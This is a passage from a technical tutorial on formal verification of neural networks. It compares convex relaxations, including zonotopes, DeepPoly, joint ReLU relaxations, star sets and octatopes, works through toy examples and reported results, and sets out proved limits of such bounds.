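Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a larger network. The linear program gave much tighter bounds than back-substitution with untuned slopes, but tuning the slopes soon gave tighter bounds than the linear program. A new linear program built from the tuned ranges was slightly tighter still. They mainly used α-CROWN inside branch and bound, which splits ReLUs into cases and bounds each case separately.

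### Several neurons at once

In the toy network, neither a different choice of slopes nor the triangle program lowers the upper bound on x11 below 5.5. Both methods enclose the ReLUs as if x3 and x4 could take any pair of values in the square [-2, 2] × [-2, 2]. The pairs that can actually occur fill only the diamond |x3| + |x4| ≤ 2, which has half the area.

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues recover this information by enclosing several ReLUs together. Their framework, k-ReLU, takes k neurons at a time, and with k = 2 it finds the inequality

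2·x5 + 2·x6 − x3 − x4 ≤ 2.

The inequality can be checked using 2·ReLU(t) − t = |t|. Its left side equals |x3| + |x4|, so it is the diamond rewritten in terms of the outputs. Since x3 + x4 = 2·x1, it gives x5 + x6 ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2, the relation that the full domain found. So x9 ≤ 2, and x10 ≤ 2, which gives x11 ≤ 5. This bound is exact, as is the new range of x11 − x12, [1, 3].

This inequality also makes the upper lines for x5 and x6 redundant. Since 2·x6 − x4 is never negative, dropping it leaves 2·x5 − x3 ≤ 2, which is the upper line x5 ≤ ½x3 + 1.

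For a group of k ReLUs, the method works as follows:

1. Bound every sum of the k inputs in which each input has coefficient -1, 0 or 1. DeepPoly can do this by back-substitution. There are 3^k − 1 such sums, not counting the one with only zeros.
2. Cut the region that these bounds describe into 2^k pieces by the signs of the inputs. In each piece, every ReLU is linear.
3. Compute the convex hull of the pieces in 2k dimensions, one for each input and output.
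4. Add the hull's inequalities to the linear program.

This means 8 bounds, 4 pieces and 4 dimensions for k = 2, and 242 bounds, 32 pieces and 10 dimensions for k = 5, where exact hulls take much more computation. The framework can then approximate the result by combining the hulls of smaller groups, such as the ten groups of three within a group of five.

Grouping helps only when the bounds in step 1 relate the inputs to each other. If those bounds described only a box, the joint hull would be the product of the separate triangles.

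In deep networks the gain can be very large. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues pushed a small region around a digit image through nine layers of 200 neurons and measured the volume of the box around the ten outputs. It was 4.5 × 10^14 with separate triangles, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with triples. Volume exaggerates the difference in ten dimensions, but the box's sides were still about eight times shorter on average with triples than with triangles. On 100 regions for a small convolutional network, the verifier proved 20 robust with triangles and 35 with joint relaxations. It groups ReLUs with large triangles together, but it still proved 34 with random groups, so the choice of groups hardly mattered in this test.

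A layer of 100 neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three, which is too many to use all of them. k-ReLU divides the layer into groups that don't overlap, so it misses relations between neurons in different groups. PRIMA allows overlapping groups, typically of three to five neurons, and limits how many neurons any two groups may share. More groups and more overlap give tighter bounds but take longer to compute.

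To reduce this computation, PRIMA replaces the exact hull with an approximation that can be computed in polynomial time. It splits the group's input region one variable at a time, encloses the activation on each piece between linear bounds, and builds the joint shape by solving a series of lower-dimensional problems. Müller and colleagues report that this lets PRIMA process up to a hundred times as many groups. Because the method needs only linear bounds on the activation over each piece, it also works for sigmoid, tanh and max pooling, which k-ReLU does not cover.

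Joint relaxations still enclose each layer in a convex shape, and there are proved limits to what such shapes can bound exactly.

### The domains side by side

On the toy network, the domains give these bounds:

| Domain | x11 | x11 − x12 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (last layer folded for the difference) | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | [-0.25, 5.5] | [0.25, 4] |
| DeepPoly | [1, 5.5] | [1, 4] |
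| Triangle with linear programming | [1, 5.5] | [1, 4] |
| Two ReLUs jointly | [1, 5] | [1, 3] |
| Full polyhedra (exact here) | [1, 5] | [1, 3] |

For a single ReLU with its input in [-1, 3], the enclosures in the plane of x and y are:

| Domain | Constraints on y | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 ≤ y ≤ 3 | 12 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | ¾x ≤ y ≤ ¾x + ¾ | 3 |
| DeepPoly | x ≤ y ≤ ¾x + ¾ | 2 |
| Triangle | 0 ≤ y, x ≤ y ≤ ¾x + ¾ | 1.5 |

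The last three share the same upper line and differ only in their lower bounds. DeepPoly's area is never larger than the zonotope's, and the two are equal only when u = −l. DeepPoly looks like the better domain in both tables, and it was more precise than DeepZ on every benchmark in Singh and colleagues' paper.

Yet neither domain is always tighter, because neither shape contains the other. At x = -1, the lower bound on y is -1 in DeepPoly and -0.75 in the zonotope. At x = 3, the zonotope's lower bound is 2.25, while DeepPoly allows only the correct value, 3. The weights in later layers determine which of the extra points matter.

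DeepZ is more precise than DeepPoly on the network ReLU(x) − ½x from the zonotope section. For x in [-2, 2], DeepZ gives the exact range [0, 1]. DeepPoly gives [-1, 1], because its lower line y = 0 leaves a lower bound of −½x, which falls to -1 at x = 2. DeepPoly is more precise on the toy network, where its margin is 1 and DeepZ's is 0.25.

In CROWN's terms, DeepZ and DeepPoly are the same method with different lower slopes. Singh and colleagues note that DeepZ is exactly as precise as Fast-Lin on feedforward ReLU networks, and Fast-Lin is CROWN with the lower slope u/(u − l). This slope makes the upper and lower lines parallel, so back-substitution gets the same coefficients from either line, and the gap between them corresponds to the zonotope's new noise symbol. α-CROWN searches over slopes that include both DeepZ's and DeepPoly's, so the best bound in its search space is at least as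 tight as either of theirs, though the gradient steps may not find it.

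## Shapes between the three

Zonotopes pass through a network cheaply but usually can't represent the result of a cut. Polyhedra can, but operations on them take exponential time in the worst case. Several other shapes lie between the two. They keep the zonotope's formula,

x = c + Gε,

but replace the plain zonotope's constraint, that each coefficient in ε lies in [-1, 1], with others. Affine layers still change only c and G, so they lose no precision. Tighter constraints on the coefficients allow a closer fit at a ReLU, but the verifier then has to solve a harder problem each time it reads off a bound.

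### Constrained zonotopes

A constrained zonotope adds linear constraints on the noise symbols. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) pictures it as the shadow of a constrained cube. AI2's four points show the gain. The box around them is x1 = 1 + ε1, x2 = 2 + ε2. Now add the constraints

ε1 − ε2 ≤ 1, ε1 + ε2 ≤ 1, ε2 − 2ε1 ≤ 1.

These constraints are the inequalities x2 ≥ x1, x1 + x2 ≤ 4 and x2 ≤ 2·x1 + 1 written in terms of the symbols, so the result is exactly the polyhedron of area 2. With enough constraints, a zonotope can represent any bounded polyhedron.

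Cuts are exact too. The half-space v·x ≤ d becomes one more constraint on the symbols, (v·G)ε ≤ d − v·c.

The original definition, from control engineering, uses equations Aε = b instead of inequalities. The two forms describe the same sets, because an equation can be written as a pair of inequalities, and an inequality can be turned into an equation by adding a new symbol for the slack. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) chose inequalities because their verifier has to record a pair of them for a ReLU.

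At an unstable ReLU, PyRAT applies DeepZ's rule and adds the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The upper side of DeepZ's parallelogram is already the upper line of the triangle relaxation, so the two constraints reduce the parallelogram to the triangle. A layer with p unstable neurons adds 2p constraints.

To find a bound, the verifier now has to minimise or maximise an expression subject to all these constraints. PyRAT does this without a linear programming solver. Each constraint states that some expression is never negative, so subtracting a nonnegative multiple of it from the expression being minimised never raises its value. The result is an affine expression in the symbols, and its minimum can be computed by summing the absolute values of its coefficients.

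In the toy network, the plain zonotope gives x7 = x5 + x6 a range of [-1, 3]. The constraints include x5 ≥ 0 and x6 ≥ 0. Subtracting w times each from x7 leaves (1 − w)·x7, which leads to these lower bounds:

| Weight w | Lower bound for x7 |
|---|---|
| 0 | -1 |
| 0.5 | -0.5 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | -1.5 |

All four bounds are valid, and the best one is exact. PyRAT searches for good weights by gradient ascent and can stop at any step, much as α-CROWN does with its slopes. x7 is never negative, so its ReLU is stable and x11 − x12 lies in [1, 4], the same range that the triangle and linear programming give.

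Because outputs and inputs share noise symbols, a constraint on an output also constrains the inputs. DeepZ's expression for the toy network is

x11 − x12 = 2.125 + 0.75ε1 + 0.375(ε3 + ε4 + ε5),

where ε1 is the input x1. The last three symbols can lower the difference by at most 1.125, so it can be 1 or less only if x1 ≤ 0. A search for such inputs can therefore discard half of the input square at once. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use this step to enclose the points where a network outputs exactly 0. They repeatedly split the input region, cut each part in this way and drop the parts that can't contain such a point.

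### Star sets

A star set lets the coefficients range over any polyhedron Aε ≤ b, without also requiring them to lie in a cube. For bounded sets, it can represent the same shapes as a constrained zonotope. *NNV* (2020), which presents a verifier of that name, traces star sets to work on simulating large linear systems.

Cutting a star set, like cutting a constrained zonotope, only adds a constraint. Star sets also avoid the step that takes the most computation in the full polyhedra domain, which is eliminating the old variables at every affine layer. They keep the old variables in the description, so each bound requires solving a linear program over all of them.

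The exact ReLU rule for stars handles one neuron at a time:

1. Solve linear programs to find the range of the neuron's input.
2. If the neuron is stable, keep its row of c and G or set it to 0.
3. If it is unstable, make two copies of the star. One gets the constraint that the input is at least 0 and keeps the row. The other gets the opposite constraint, and its row becomes 0.

In the toy network, the coefficients are the inputs x1 and x2. Splitting at x3 and x4 divides the input square along its diagonals into four triangles, each with its own star. On the right-hand triangle, both ReLUs are on, so x7 = 2·x1 and x8 = 2·x2. Since x8 can have either sign there, that star must be split once more. In the other three stars, x8 never changes sign. The analysis therefore ends with five stars, although the four ReLUs have 16 on/off patterns. The union of the five stars is the exact set of outputs.

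No step introduces a new variable, so every point in a final star still corresponds to an actual input. If a star contains a bad output, the linear program that finds it also gives the input that causes it.

The number of stars can double at each unstable neuron. Constrained zonotopes have the same problem. *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis* (2021) describes an exact rule that turns one constrained zonotope into 2^n at a layer of n neurons. The method then discards the empty ones.

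The approximate rule for stars always produces a single star, without splitting. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) describes the rule for images. Each unstable ReLU gets a new variable for its output, constrained by the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation. Computing a neuron's exact range requires solving linear programs, so the method first finds the neurons that might be unstable and computes exact ranges only for those. NNV now also offers a relaxed star, which can be looser still. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), a parameter controls the extra looseness, and at 0 the relaxed star is the same as the approximate one.

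What control engineers call a hybrid zonotope also stays exact, by keeping both cases of a ReLU in one shape with a symbol that can only be -1 or 1. A layer of d neurons adds d such symbols, 4d ordinary ones and 3d constraints, so the description does not double at each neuron. But a set with k two-valued symbols is a union of up to 2^k constrained zonotopes, and computing a bound requires solving a mixed-integer program. Lemesle and colleagues report that this works only for small networks so far.

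### Hexatopes and octatopes

In *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024) looked for constraints richer than those of a cube but easier to optimise over than those of a general polyhedron. In a hexatope, the coefficients satisfy difference constraints, εi − εj ≤ b. In an octatope, they satisfy constraints of the form ±εi ± εj ≤ b, which include bounds on a single coefficient. Every hexatope is an octatope, and every octatope is a star set.

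The three constraints added to the box around AI2's points happen to illustrate the hierarchy. The first, ε1 − ε2 ≤ 1, is a difference constraint. The second, ε1 + ε2 ≤ 1, fits only an octagon, and the third, ε2 − 2ε1 ≤ 1, fits neither. If the coefficients stay those of the box, the tightest enclosures are:

| Constraints on ε1 and ε2 | Area | Whole-number points |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 4 | 9 |
| Differences as well | 3 | 7 |
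| Octagon | 2.5 | 6 |
| Any linear constraints | 2 | 5 |

The second row is AI2's hexagon again.

Optimising a weighted sum of symbols under difference constraints is a minimum-cost flow problem. Adding up constraints with nonnegative weights gives an upper bound on the sum. Using εi − εj ≤ b with weight f adds f to the coefficient of εi, subtracts f from that of εj and adds f·b to the bound, like shipping f units from place j to place i at a price of b per unit. The best bound is the price of the cheapest shipment that produces the sum's coefficients. Bounds on a single symbol count as routes to or from an extra place 0.

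On the hexagon, y1 = 2·x1 − x2 equals 2ε1 − ε2. The shipment must deliver two units to place 1 and collect one from place 2, and every route costs 1 per unit. The cheapest plan sends one unit from place 2 to place 1 and another from place 0 to place 1. Its total cost is 2, which is the exact upper bound of y1 on the hexagon. A plain box has no direct route from place 2 to place 1, so the unit from place 2 has to go to place 0 and both units for place 1 have to come from place 0, for a total of 3.

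For an octatope, the verifier represents each coefficient by two nodes, which roughly doubles the size of the graph. Some algorithms solve minimum-cost flow in a number of steps that depends only on the size of the graph, not on the size of the numbers. No such algorithm was known for general linear programs when Bak and colleagues wrote.

Octagons are weakest at handling cuts, because a cut generally adds a constraint that an octagon cannot express, and the verifier has to enclose the result in a new octagon. With fixed generators, a tightest octagon always exists, unlike a tightest zonotope, but finding it takes a linear program for every pair of coefficients and every choice of signs. The new octagon may also be no smaller than the old one. For example, cutting the octagon of area 2.5 with ε2 − 2ε1 ≤ 1 leaves the polyhedron of area 2, but the tightest octagon around that polyhedron is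 the original octagon.

Bak and colleagues tested the new shapes as helpers for exact star analysis. Solving linear programs to decide which neurons need splitting takes most of the time in that analysis. They therefore carried a second, looser shape alongside each star. If the looser shape already shows that a neuron is stable, the verifier can skip the linear program. After each split, the verifier may also solve linear programs to tighten the looser shape around the cut star. They ran this on seven combinations of collision-avoidance networks and properties. For one of them (network 1–6, property 3), the numbers of linear programs were:

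| Helper shape | To find neuron ranges | To tighten the helper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Zonotope, ignoring cuts | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Zonotope, tightened | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

The octatope's first-column count is close to the best possible, since 1,886 of the neuron checks were on neurons that really were unstable. But tightening the octatope took more linear programs than it saved. In all seven combinations, the octatope needed more linear programs in total than using no helper, and the zonotope that ignored cuts needed the fewest.

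The flow algorithm did not yet save time either. In one run with 38,748 optimisations, a Python implementation took about 1.9 milliseconds per call and failed on 0.65% of them, while the commercial solver Gurobi solved the same problems as linear programs in 0.17 milliseconds each. Bak and colleagues conclude that an overall speed-up will need better tightening methods and better flow solvers.

### Zonotopes with a separate box error

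Another modification makes the zonotope's description smaller instead of its fit tighter. It stores errors that affect only one neuron apart from the generators:

x = c + Gε + Bη,

where B is a diagonal matrix and each ηi lies in [-1, 1]. This shape is also known as a hybrid zonotope, although it has nothing to do with the two-valued symbols above. As a set it is an ordinary zonotope, but the box part takes only one number per neuron. An unstable ReLU multiplies the neuron's row of G by DeepZ's slope λ and turns its box radius b into λb + μ, so it adds no generator. The saving lasts until the next affine layer, which mixes the neurons and turns the box errors back into full generators.

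Müller, Fischer and colleagues built the CH-zonotope on this idea in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023). It is designed for networks that apply one layer repeatedly until the values settle at a fixpoint. They tested it on the monDEQ, an architecture that has exactly one fixpoint for each input.

Because a verifier can't follow an unlimited number of steps, it can instead check whether a shape maps into itself. For example, the layer s → ReLU(½s + x), with x in [0, 1], maps the interval [0, 3] to [0, 2.5], which lies inside [0, 3]. Once s is in [0, 3], it stays there, so every fixpoint must be there too. Further steps tighten the bound to [0, 2.25] and then closer to the true range, [0, 2].

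With hundreds of neurons, the containment test must be fast, but the exact test for zonotopes is coNP-hard. A CH-zonotope used as the outer shape therefore has a square, invertible generator matrix. The verifier restores this form by order reduction along PCA axes, which also keeps the description at a fixed size.

Suppose first that the shapes have the same centre and no box errors. The verifier writes each generator of the inner shape as a combination of the outer generators. For each outer generator, it then adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. If no sum exceeds 1, the inner shape fits inside the outer one. For example, with the toy network's outputs and the tilted box from the section on zonotopes, the outer generators are (1.875, 0) and (1.5, 1.5).

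| Symbol | Inner generator | Share of (1.875, 0) | Share of (1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε1 | (0.75, 0) | 0.4 | 0 |
| ε2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1/3 |
| ε3 | (0.625, 0.25) | 0.2 | 1/6 |
| ε4 | (0.125, -0.25) | 0.2 | 1/6 |
| ε5 | (0.375, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |
| ε6 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1/3 |
| Sum | | 1 | 1 |

Both sums are exactly 1, so the tilted box contains the outputs and touches them on every side. If the shapes have box errors or different centres, the test first covers as much of these as it can with the outer box and treats the rest as extra generators. It can then miss a true containment, but it never reports a false one.

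The test takes on the order of p³ time for p neurons, compared with about p⁶ for an earlier approximate test based on linear programming. For 100 neurons, that is a million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Müller and colleagues report that their verifier, Craft, was about 100 times as fast as earlier verifiers for monDEQs, handled models about 10 times as large and certified accuracies 25% higher.

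### What each shape makes exact

| Shape | Constraints on the coefficients | Problem solved for a bound | Affine map | Half-space cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | each in [-1, 1] | sum of absolute values | exact | enclosed |
| Zonotope with box error, CH-zonotope | each in [-1, 1] | sum of absolute values | exact, but adds generators | enclosed |
| Hexatope | differences of two | minimum-cost flow | exact | enclosed |
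| Octatope | sums and differences of two | minimum-cost flow on a doubled graph | exact | enclosed |
| Constrained zonotope | each in [-1, 1], plus any linear constraints | linear program | exact | exact |
| Star set | any linear constraints | linear program | exact | exact |

### Differential zonotopes

Some properties compare two runs, such as whether removing small weights from a network to make it faster leaves its outputs nearly the same. Bounding each network separately and subtracting the results gives loose bounds on the difference, because the errors of the two analyses add up.

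*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the function ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), which is the toy network's x7, for inputs in [0, 1]. When two identical copies receive the same input, DeepZ's rule adds a new symbol with coefficient ½ to each copy, because the second ReLU is unstable. The two symbols stand for the same error, but the zonotopes treat them as independent. Subtracting one zonotope from the other therefore gives a difference in [-1, 1], although the true difference is 0.

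Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, introduced differential zonotopes to avoid this. Their verifier, VeryDiff, propagates a third zonotope for the difference alongside the two for the networks. If the networks have values x and y before an affine layer, the difference after it is

(W1x + b1) − (W2y + b2) = W1(x − y) + (W1 − W2)y + (b1 − b2).

The first term carries the old difference forward, and the others are small if the weights are similar. For a ReLU, the rule depends on whether each network's neuron is on, off or unstable. If both are unstable, the verifier uses the fact that ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) always lies between 0 and x − y. In the example, the difference starts at 0 and stays there, which proves that the copies agree.

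Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN on pairs of networks in which the second was a pruned version of the first, sometimes with further training. α,β-CROWN analysed each pair as one combined network. VeryDiff proved that the two networks' outputs stayed within a given tolerance of each other in 150 collision-avoidance cases, against 121 for α,β-CROWN, and in 352 digit-classifier cases, against 175. α,β-CROWN found more violations on the digit classifiers, 110 against 62.

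Tracking the difference between the two networks only slowed VeryDiff down when the property to prove was that both always assign the same label. Suppose the first network scores label k above label j by a margin m, and the second network's margin differs from m by at most 1. The second margin is then at least m − 1. If all we know is that m is positive, m − 1 could be negative, so we can't conclude that the second network also scores k above j.

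Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the first network is confident. If its softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, gives label k a probability of at least δ, then k's score exceeds every other label's score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9 this margin is about 2.2, so a difference of 1 can't change the label. With this property, VeryDiff proved 77 cases on particle physics classifiers, while α,β-CROWN proved 18.

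Athavale and colleagues use the same idea for global robustness, which concerns two different inputs to one network. They require nearby inputs to get the same label only if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold on one of the inputs (the asymmetric property) or on both (the symmetric property). Without the threshold, the property could not hold, because some nearby pairs always lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

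The starting shapes need some care. Let x and y lie in [0, 1] and differ by at most 0.1. If both inputs used only the same symbol, they would always be equal, and the proof would miss every other pair. With separate symbols they could differ by 1. The solution is a large shared part and a small private one:

x = 0.5 + 0.45ε1 + 0.05ε2
y = 0.5 + 0.45ε1 + 0.05ε3

Each input then ranges over exactly [0, 1], and their difference, 0.05ε2 − 0.05ε3, over exactly [-0.1, 0.1].

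If the proof fails, the verifier splits a symbol's range instead of the input region. Cutting the inputs at 0.5 would miss pairs such as 0.47 and 0.53, which lie on opposite sides of the cut. Splitting ε1 at 0 gives the overlapping regions [0, 0.55] and [0.45, 1], and every allowed pair lies entirely in at least one of them.

Athavale and colleagues tested their verifier, TwoSafe, with a limit of two hours. An earlier verifier for this kind of property had handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. For inputs that differ by at most 0.001 in each coordinate, the lowest confidence thresholds that TwoSafe could prove were:

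| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier | 16 | 80 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |

The largest network was among the easiest to verify, and its proofs needed no splitting. Its developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. The collision-avoidance proof at 0.6 took 168,798 splits and covers only part of the input space. TwoSafe found no input in that region on which the network reaches the required confidence, so the guarantee may not apply to any input there.

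## What convex shapes cannot bound exactly, and what splitting buys

On the toy network, a tight enough convex shape gave exact bounds. On some other networks, even the tightest convex shapes that a verifier can pass from layer to layer give inexact bounds. To get an exact answer there, the verifier has to divide the problem into parts and bound each part separately.

### Intervals and the absolute value

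A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x in [-1, 1], intervals give [0, 1] for each ReLU and therefore [0, 2] for the sum, although the true range is [0, 1]. DeepZ encloses the two ReLUs in

½x + ¼ + ¼ε2 and −½x + ¼ + ¼ε3.

The terms in x cancel, so the sum ranges over exactly [0, 1]. DeepPoly also gives this range, because its upper lines, ½x + ½ and −½x + ½, add up to 1 and its lower lines add up to 0.

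Both methods benefit here from the symmetry of the interval. For x in [-1, 2], |x| ranges over [0, 2], but DeepZ's lower bound is −⅓ and DeepPoly's is −1. DeepPoly's error arises because it chooses the lower line that gives the smaller area, which is x for the first ReLU and 0 for the second. If the lower line is always y = 0, the bounds on this network are exact on every interval. Baader and colleagues prove that the same holds for any convex piecewise linear function of one input with finitely many pieces, if the network has the right form. The triangle relaxation is less sensitive to the form and is exact even for ReLU(x) − ½x, the network for ½|x| on which DeepPoly was looser than DeepZ.

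No ReLU network for |x| has exact interval bounds on every input interval. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) derives this from a more general theorem. If a ReLU network gives several inputs the same output v, then some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs has interval bounds that still contain v.

The function |x| equals 1 at both −1 and 1. By the theorem, there is an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 whose output bounds contain 1, although |x| stays below 1 on it. For the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), one such interval is [−½, ½], whose output bounds are [0, 1].

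The theorem also limits classifiers. Suppose a network has to give a positive output at 0 and a negative output at -2 and 2, and we want to prove each label for all inputs up to the midpoints -1 and 1. The function 1 − |x| has these labels. But any continuous function with these labels must equal 0 at both midpoints, so for every ReLU network that has them, whatever its size or architecture, there is some input interval strictly between the midpoints where the computed interval bounds contain 0 and the proof fails. With 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for instance, intervals prove robustness around 0 only for ε below ½.

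Networks with one hidden layer do worse. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, and require outputs that alternate between -1 and 1. If the region around each point has radius α of at most 1, intervals can't prove such a network robust on every region once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounded up). For α = ½, nine points are enough to rule out a proof, even though neighboring regions are one unit apart.

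### Nearly exact bounds, but for a different network

An earlier theorem seems to contradict this. Let f be any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and let δ > 0 be any error. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that some ReLU network approximates f and has interval bounds on every box in the region that are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on that box.

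The two results are compatible because one rules out zero error, while the other allows any positive error δ, with a different network for each δ. In the three-point example, the minimum of 1 − |x| on [−ε, ε] is 1 − ε, so a network with δ = 0.005 is enough to prove robustness for ε = 0.99. But as ε approaches 1, this minimum falls below any fixed δ.

The construction cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and gives each slice its own subnetwork. Clipping keeps each subnetwork's interval bounds within the height of its slice. For any box, the bounds are exact for slices well below f's minimum on that box, which are full, and for slices well above its maximum, which are empty. Only the few slices near that minimum or maximum can therefore add error.

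These subnetworks can be enormous, because each one is a sum of bumps over blocks of a fine grid, and the number of blocks grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

A verifier, however, receives an already trained network, and the theorem does not tighten that network's bounds. It guarantees only that another network computes nearly the same function and has tight interval bounds. One would have to find that network and deploy it instead. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extends the theorem to other activation functions and shows that no efficient method can construct such networks in general, whichever abstract domain it uses.

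### The single-neuron barrier

With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation can fail to give an exact bound. A network can compute max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie in [0, 1], then x − y lies in [-1, 1], and the upper line of the triangle is ½(x − y) + ½. Adding y gives ½x + ½y + ½, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1.

Rewriting the network doesn't help. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max has exact triangle bounds on every box:

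1. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces. Somewhere on the line x = y there is therefore a point with a small box around it in which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line.
2. On this box, a network with a single ReLU, b + w1·x + w2·y + α·ReLU(x − y), can replace the original without loosening the triangle bounds.
3. The only network of this form that computes max is y + ReLU(x − y). On a square box, its upper bound is too high by half the length of a side.

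Any method that encloses each ReLU on its own is at most as tight as the triangle, so the theorem also applies to DeepZ, DeepPoly and every choice of slopes in CROWN. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier. The failure on max is surprising because max never decreases in either input, so running the network at two corners of the box, (0, 0) and (1, 1), gives the exact range.

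Joint relaxations can overcome this barrier, but k-ReLU doesn't here because it groups only unstable ReLUs and this network has just one. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) instead encloses the ReLU's output jointly with x − y and y. Since x is at most 1, ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y. Adding y to both sides gives the exact upper bound of 1. Repeating this step gives exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs.

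### A point that no input reaches

Joint relaxations have a limit of their own, however many neurons they enclose together. Mao and colleagues show this with two inputs in [-1, 1] and the layer

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

The output is |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which takes four more ReLUs.

The pairs (u1, u2) that can occur fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus a spike along each axis from 1 to 2. The input (-1, -1) reaches the tip (2, 0), and (-1, 1) reaches the tip (0, 2). The minimum output over these pairs is 1. But a convex shape that contains both tips also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0, so the lower bound it gives is at most 0.

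AI2's four points had the same problem at the midpoint (1, 2) because their input set had a gap. Here the input region is a box, and the network's first layer creates the gap.

Constraints from later layers can't remove the point (1, 1) if each constraint links only neighbouring layers. Each later layer's enclosure must be sound for every point in the shape it receives, so it includes a valid output for (1, 1). This holds for every layer-by-layer relaxation, including the full polyhedra domain.

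The error can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying the output by T raises the true minimum to T but leaves the computed lower bound at 0 or below. Scaling also stretches the true range, but Mao and colleagues show that the relative error can be large too, with networks whose computed range is wider than the true range by any chosen factor.

A relaxation could enclose several consecutive layers at once, which would give exact bounds for this small example. But if enough layers that only copy their inputs are inserted between the network's two parts, no constraint involves both parts, and the bounds are inexact again. This works against every relaxation that encloses a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, even 99%. Enclosing the whole network at once would give exact bounds, but doing so is the original verification problem. The same limit holds for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

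### Two remedies

The first remedy that Mao and colleagues propose is to add a clip at the end of the network:

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n),

where y is the original output and m and n are its true minimum and maximum. The clip doesn't change the output for any input in the region. When a joint relaxation encloses the two ReLUs together, it includes the fact that their difference lies between 0 and n − m. The new bounds are therefore exactly m and n. This isn't a practical method, because building the clip requires knowing the answer.

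Mao and colleagues argue that the clip shows an advantage of joint relaxations, since a suitable network can then represent any continuous piecewise linear function with exact bounds. They contrast this with the result about max and the triangle relaxation. But that result concerns networks that must be exact on every box, while the clip works for one fixed region, where even intervals are enough. For example, if v is the output of the max network on [0, 1] × [0, 1], then 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(v)), which clips v to [0, 1], has the exact interval bounds [0, 1]. Their treatment of max itself is stronger evidence for joint relaxations, because it is exact on every box.

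The second remedy leaves the network alone and divides the input region. In the example with the unreachable point, four parts are enough, one for each combination of states of the first two ReLUs:

- Both on: the output is at least 2 − u1 − u2, which equals 3 + 2·x1 and so is at least 1.
- Only one on (two parts): the other ReLU outputs 0, so its absolute value is 1 and the total is at least 1.
- Both off: the output is 2.

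The lowest of these bounds is 1, the true minimum. More generally, the tightest layerwise relaxation is exact on any part whose image remains a convex polyhedron after every layer.

### Several shapes instead of one

AI2 can already divide the problem inside the network. When it cuts a zonotope at an unstable ReLU, it can keep the two pieces as separate shapes instead of joining them. A property then holds if every shape satisfies it. Gehr and colleagues allow at most N shapes. If there are more, AI2 repeatedly joins the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centres until N remain.

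Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a small network for which this matters. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie in [0, 1], its hidden neurons are

r1 = ReLU(x1 − 3·x2 + 1) and r2 = ReLU(3·x2 + 1),

and the second label wins if 4.2 − 2·r1 − 0.1·r2 is positive. The true minimum of this margin is 0.1.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Intervals, last layer folded | margin at least -0.2, not proved |
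| One zonotope, pieces joined | not proved |
| Two zonotopes, pieces kept apart | margin at least 0.1, proved |
| One zonotope with DeepZ's rule | margin at least 0.1, proved |

The last row is not in their paper but follows from the rule. The join causes the failure here, so a better rule for a single shape works as well as keeping two shapes.

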